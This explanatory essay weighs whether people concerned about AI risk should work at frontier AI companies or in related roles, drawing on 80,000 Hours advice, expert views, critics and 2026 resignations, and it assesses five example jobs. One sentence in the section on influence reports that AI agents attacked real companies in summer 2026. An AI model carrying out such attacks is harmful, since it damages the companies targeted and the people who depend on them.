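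The overall recommendation is still "it's complicated", but by 2026 people at 80,000 Hours were putting more emphasis on work outside AI companies. In May, Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026) that organisations working on the problem often needed managers, accountants and communications staff more than additional researchers. He also wanted people to build political support for a pause, because companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily. In the autumn, Rob Wiblin urged company staff to object "loudly and clearly" to misconduct, and sometimes to quit and speak out (*Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*).

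### The critics

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organization's guidelines were "very wrong". He accepts that someone can join a company to do safety work if they first check that the work is real. But he thinks people who share his fears should never help build frontier models to gain experience or influence. He estimates that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people do the dangerous work, and says there are plenty of other places to learn about AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and answers "No" to every engineer considering a job at a frontier company.

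Other critics object to 80,000 Hours' job board. In 2023 one complained privately that the board listed jobs in IT support, product management and prompt engineering at OpenAI or Anthropic, under a heading that described its listings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. Job-seekers could go straight to an application without seeing the organisation's warnings. 80,000 Hours removed two of the listings and restored links to its review, saying it had deleted the links by accident.

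In 2024 another critic asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs entirely. The manager of the job board replied that it had already cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the company. The critic asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI labelled ordinary product research "alignment". The manager said he would look at what the team published, and would reconsider if it produced no relevant safety research within about a year. That test is reasonable, but he could only identify a mislabelled team after people had joined it.

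Another commenter asked what the listings achieved, since anyone able to improve safety at OpenAI already knew it was hiring. The job board may help someone find a particular opening. But its brand could lead a hesitant applicant to think a job is safe to take, so the critics were right to ask for prominent warnings. 80,000 Hours rewrote the warnings during the discussion.

### Skills, and the time left to use them

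The most common reason for taking a questionable job is that it prepares a person for better ones. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* calls frontier companies among the best places to learn research and engineering on current AI systems. High pay also lets people save enough to take riskier jobs later, and former employees command attention. Few outsiders could have reached as many people as Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, did with the same message. His warnings reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

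Safety organisations can use more skilled people. Todd told Qureshi that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff to start only one or two each quarter. Nobody has compared people who trained at frontier companies with similar people who trained elsewhere, so it's hard to say how much better the companies are for training. 80,000 Hours names universities, government institutes and AI companies behind the frontier as alternatives.

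The case for learning first also gets weaker as AGI gets closer. A person who spends two years gaining skills has eight years to use them if AGI is ten years away, but only one if it is three years away. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Someone who accepts that estimate should be much less willing than the experts were when they answered the survey to do harmful work now for the sake of a safety career later.

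### Drift and dependence

People may also change their minds before they make the switch. Expert 4 wouldn't be surprised if someone joined a company to learn, made friends there, came to admire the systems and ended up thinking the risk is overblown. This could happen without the person ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 1 has seen employees of such companies arrive believing, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects motivated reasoning and social pressure.

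These are impressions, and it's hard to separate a company's influence from the kind of people it hires. Coxon moved in the opposite direction. After three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, he left more alarmed than most outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. So people can work at a frontier company for years and remain worried, but we learn nothing from resignations and public posts about colleagues who quietly stopped worrying.

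Money may matter more than persuasion. Pay packages often reward people for staying, at least in the first few years, and employees with shares gain from the company's success. OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. It ended the practice in May 2024 after a public outcry.

Several experts suggest precautions against drift. Expert 1 would like safety researchers to spend part of their careers inside AI companies and part outside. Expert 4 advises keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read about the risks, and would oppose taking the job without doing both. The 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' review suggests saving enough to live on for six to 12 months. Nobody has tested whether these precautions work, but savings at least make it easier to leave.

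### Influence inside a company

Expert 8 thinks safety researchers do much of their good by influencing colleagues and organisations. Expert 4 would take a capabilities role to gain influence only if the role were very senior. Expert 10 believes ordinary staff matter too, as part of a company's "conscience". But Expert 10 advises them to spend at least 95% of their time doing their jobs well, because managers listen more to high performers.

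Wiblin says pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot for the effort involved. He thinks this is partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing staff who come to see them as "the bad guys". The July 2026 employees' statement on pacing AI research may be an example. By the end of September, the heads of several companies had backed a slower pace. The employees may have influenced them, but AI agents attacked real companies that summer, which could have persuaded both staff and executives.

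Other attempts failed. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, got more than 250 employees to back a petition over a deal between Google and the Pentagon, and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that Google signed a deal that in his view set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that he resigned. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

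Staff don't always push for caution, either. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He came back with a new board that he could work with. So a worried employee may have to persuade her colleagues before she can persuade her managers.

Open disagreement can also be risky. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and, by their account, gave each a different, weak reason. It later referred to a more serious breach of trust without saying what it was. The Wall Street Journal linked the firings to a leak investigation, so they may not have been punishment for dissent. In the same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called for a change of culture across the industry, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

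Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his own exit wouldn't slow the race. He wanted the researchers who stayed to "call for different conditions", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and suggested that companies agree on the pace of development. One person who leaves quietly mostly creates a vacancy, but many who threaten to leave at once have bargaining power, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023.

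### Keeping a careful company ahead

Some people argue that helping a careful company is good even if it brings AGI forward. Suppose careful company A would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built AGI first, and its rival B a 20% chance. If a new employee makes A one in 100,000 likelier to be first, she reduces the overall risk by

10% × 1/100,000 = one in a million

An average researcher's year of work speeds up AGI by five minutes. If a year's delay would cut the risk by one percentage point, those five minutes add about one in ten million to it, and the benefit is ten times the harm. But if A is only one percentage point safer than B, the benefit and harm cancel out, and if B speeds up to keep pace with A, her work may do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is.

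Some evidence suggests that companies differ. When 80,000 Hours updated its review, the monitoring project AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic first for its efforts to avoid extreme risks, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. Anthropic also adopted a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, which linked stronger models to stricter safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced similar frameworks within about a year. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's technical staff understand the risks noticeably better than staff at other companies, but still not well enough.

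Competition may reduce these differences. Anthropic has since removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control a model's risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In autumn 2026, Anthropic was privately promoting a draft federal law that, in Wiblin's view, would make it very hard for anyone to stop dangerous training. The Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a single court in Washington that a risk was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic didn't want to give more power to an administration that had been hostile to it, but he thinks states should have kept the power to act. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft after heavy criticism.

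Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 partly because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown (Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report). In his posts, he described colleagues who understood the danger but thought they had to build the technology first because nobody else would behave responsibly (printed in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

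That reply weakens the case for Anthropic more than an outsider's criticism would. A company without a plan may still be safer than its rivals, but an applicant has less reason to assume a ten-point difference. She also has reason to check 80,000 Hours' advice against sources with no connection to Anthropic, though the connection doesn't make the advice wrong. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and wrote an article that its review recommends on what AI companies can do.

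### Five jobs

When judging a job, it is useful to ask whether the work removes a bottleneck to AGI, who gets the result, who would do the work otherwise, and what else it achieves. The experts didn't assess all five jobs discussed here, so some verdicts attributed to them are inferences from their general advice.

### A student of machine-learning theory

Most theory projects explain something about learning without making a large model better. The student will probably publish her thesis, so frontier developers can read it, but they are unlikely to find much they can use. The main benefit is what she learns by writing it. If she chose another topic, perhaps nobody would write this thesis. She is therefore harder to replace than an engineer, but that hardly matters when the thesis has so little effect on AGI.

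Expert 6 says that theory projects need less scrutiny, and tells students to choose whatever will teach them most. Even Expert 5's objection to publishing covers only advances in capabilities, which most theses don't contain.

The exceptions are theories that save compute. For example, Greg Yang and colleagues used a theory of very wide networks to let developers choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. If the student found something like that, Expert 3 would want her to keep it private, while Expert 6 would ask whether it clearly helped alignment. She may not know in advance whether her project will lead to such a theory, but she can talk to her supervisor and a few cautious researchers before releasing an unexpected result.

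### An engineer applying AI to medical images

An engineer trains a model to find tumours on scans, using labelled scans and published methods. Hospitals use the detector, and improving it doesn't help a company train a general model. If she declined the job, a competitor might build a similar product a little later, so some patients would wait longer.

The product can be useful without replacing doctors. Todd says radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and estimates that automating the routine part makes them 20–30% more productive. A more accurate detector could also catch tumours that doctors miss.

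80,000 Hours recommends such companies, including medical ones, to people who want AI skills without speeding up frontier AI. Expert 6 expects the job's effects on the real-world problem and the person's career to matter more than any effect on AGI. Expert 5 would probably accept the job too, as long as the company kept its code closed and didn't set off a rush of investment. Expert 9 might argue that a very talented engineer should work on alignment instead. That objection is about what else she could do with her time, since her work on scans does very little to bring AGI closer.

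Her answer would change if she worked on a general method for training image models with less compute. She would then be in the same position as the translation researcher in the first section, whatever her employer sold.

### A maintainer of an open-source training framework

A framework maintainer may spend one week correcting the documentation and the next making training faster on thousands of chips. The second task removes a bottleneck for everyone, including the most careless company. A lasting 1% speedup is equivalent to about four days of growth in the world's AI computing power, which is more than 1,000 times the five minutes the average researcher contributes in a year.

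Other people often work on the same problem, though. If someone else would have found the same 1% a month later, the field gains at most 1% of a month, or about seven hours. Large companies also employ engineers who can write their own improvements, so a volunteer may help universities and small companies more than frontier developers. The benefits are just as widely spread, since safety researchers, hospitals and students use the same software.

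Expert 5 would reject the job because it involves open-source code. Expert 6's warning about public work on AGI bottlenecks would cover the training speedups. Expert 10 could reply that one engineer's effect is usually small and that the experience is valuable. All three could probably accept a maintainer who concentrated on security fixes or tools for examining models, though Expert 5 would still prefer closed code. They would disagree most sharply about work on large-scale training, which the maintainer can't keep private because the job is to release it publicly.

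### An AI chip designer

Faster chips remove an obstacle for anyone who can afford them. A chip company usually keeps its designs secret but sells the chips to competing developers, so secrecy doesn't keep the extra computing power from them. This is a weakness in Expert 5's rule that closed work is cooperative and open work isn't, because a chip designer can follow the rule and still supply all the competitors.

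Once everyone owns the new chip, a 1% faster chip adds about as much computing power as 1% faster software, but a software update can speed up chips already in use. A new chip design takes two or three years to develop and improves only the chips sold afterwards. If a chip designer turned down the job, the company would probably hire someone else, but experienced designers are hard to find, so the replacement might be less productive. Faster chips also benefit science, medicine and games, though AI data centres now buy most of the chips.

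In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed improving hardware as work to avoid without strong trust in the employer. In its current review, it says many of the considerations it discusses also apply to Nvidia. Its 2023 review had mentioned Nvidia as a possible employer because big technology companies needed more people who cared about safety. But 80,000 Hours guessed that Nvidia was a worse choice for most readers because the company had no team working on existential risk.

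Better chips add to an overhang, as more efficient software does. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that Altman's large ventures in computing power seemed to undermine OpenAI's argument that developing AI quickly was safer because society would have time to adapt.

Hardware experts could also help governments monitor large training runs or enforce a treaty like MIRI's. 80,000 Hours published a separate career review on AI hardware in September 2023. Expert 1's advice about learning useful skills could support an engineer spending a few years at a chip company to prepare for governance work. Expert 9 would probably reject that plan and tell her to start on the governance work now. Expert 6 says a learning benefit isn't enough to justify work on bottlenecks, so Expert 6 would probably agree with Expert 9 if her job was to make AI chips faster. A job designing features that let inspectors check how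 a chip is used would be much easier to justify.

### A pre-training researcher at a frontier developer

Coxon was a pre-training researcher. People in this job work directly on making the next general model stronger, so the advance isn't a side effect, and the argument applies to them more strongly than to the other four jobs. If only 1,000 people were responsible for all the progress, each would bring AGI forward by about 2.6 hours a year instead of five minutes. Because the employer gets the result, keeping it secret at a leading company wouldn't prevent the speedup.

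Thousands of people want such jobs, but 80,000 Hours doubts that replaceability matters much, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. It adds that, under common-sense morality, someone who believes the work is harmful has a strong reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

The other benefits are also largest here. She would learn how frontier models are made, earn enough to leave, and perhaps influence an important company. This is why the experts divide so widely over the job:

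- Experts 3, 5 and 9 would tell her to refuse.
- Expert 6 would want a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, and wouldn't accept career benefits as a substitute.
- Expert 1 would support a junior applicant who suited the job.
- Expert 4 would favour a junior role for learning, with precautions against drift, or a very senior one for influence.
- Experts 8 and 10 would count her influence and experience heavily, and Expert 11 would ask whether she could improve trust between companies.

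The 2026 evidence makes the job harder to justify than it was when the experts wrote. Senior employees have said publicly that their companies lack a plan, and an applicant can't easily dismiss warnings from people with first-hand knowledge. There may also be less time left for a junior researcher to learn and then move to safety work. But if staff can now push companies towards a coordinated slowdown, one more worried employee may be more useful than in 2023.

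An applicant can test some of her reasons for taking a job before she accepts it. Expert 1 suggests asking about a place on the safety team, or at least a role that includes safety projects. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs into other roles during hiring, so she has reason to get a clear account of the work she would do. She could also ask what happens to her shares if she leaves after a year, and whether she would be free to criticise the company afterwards.
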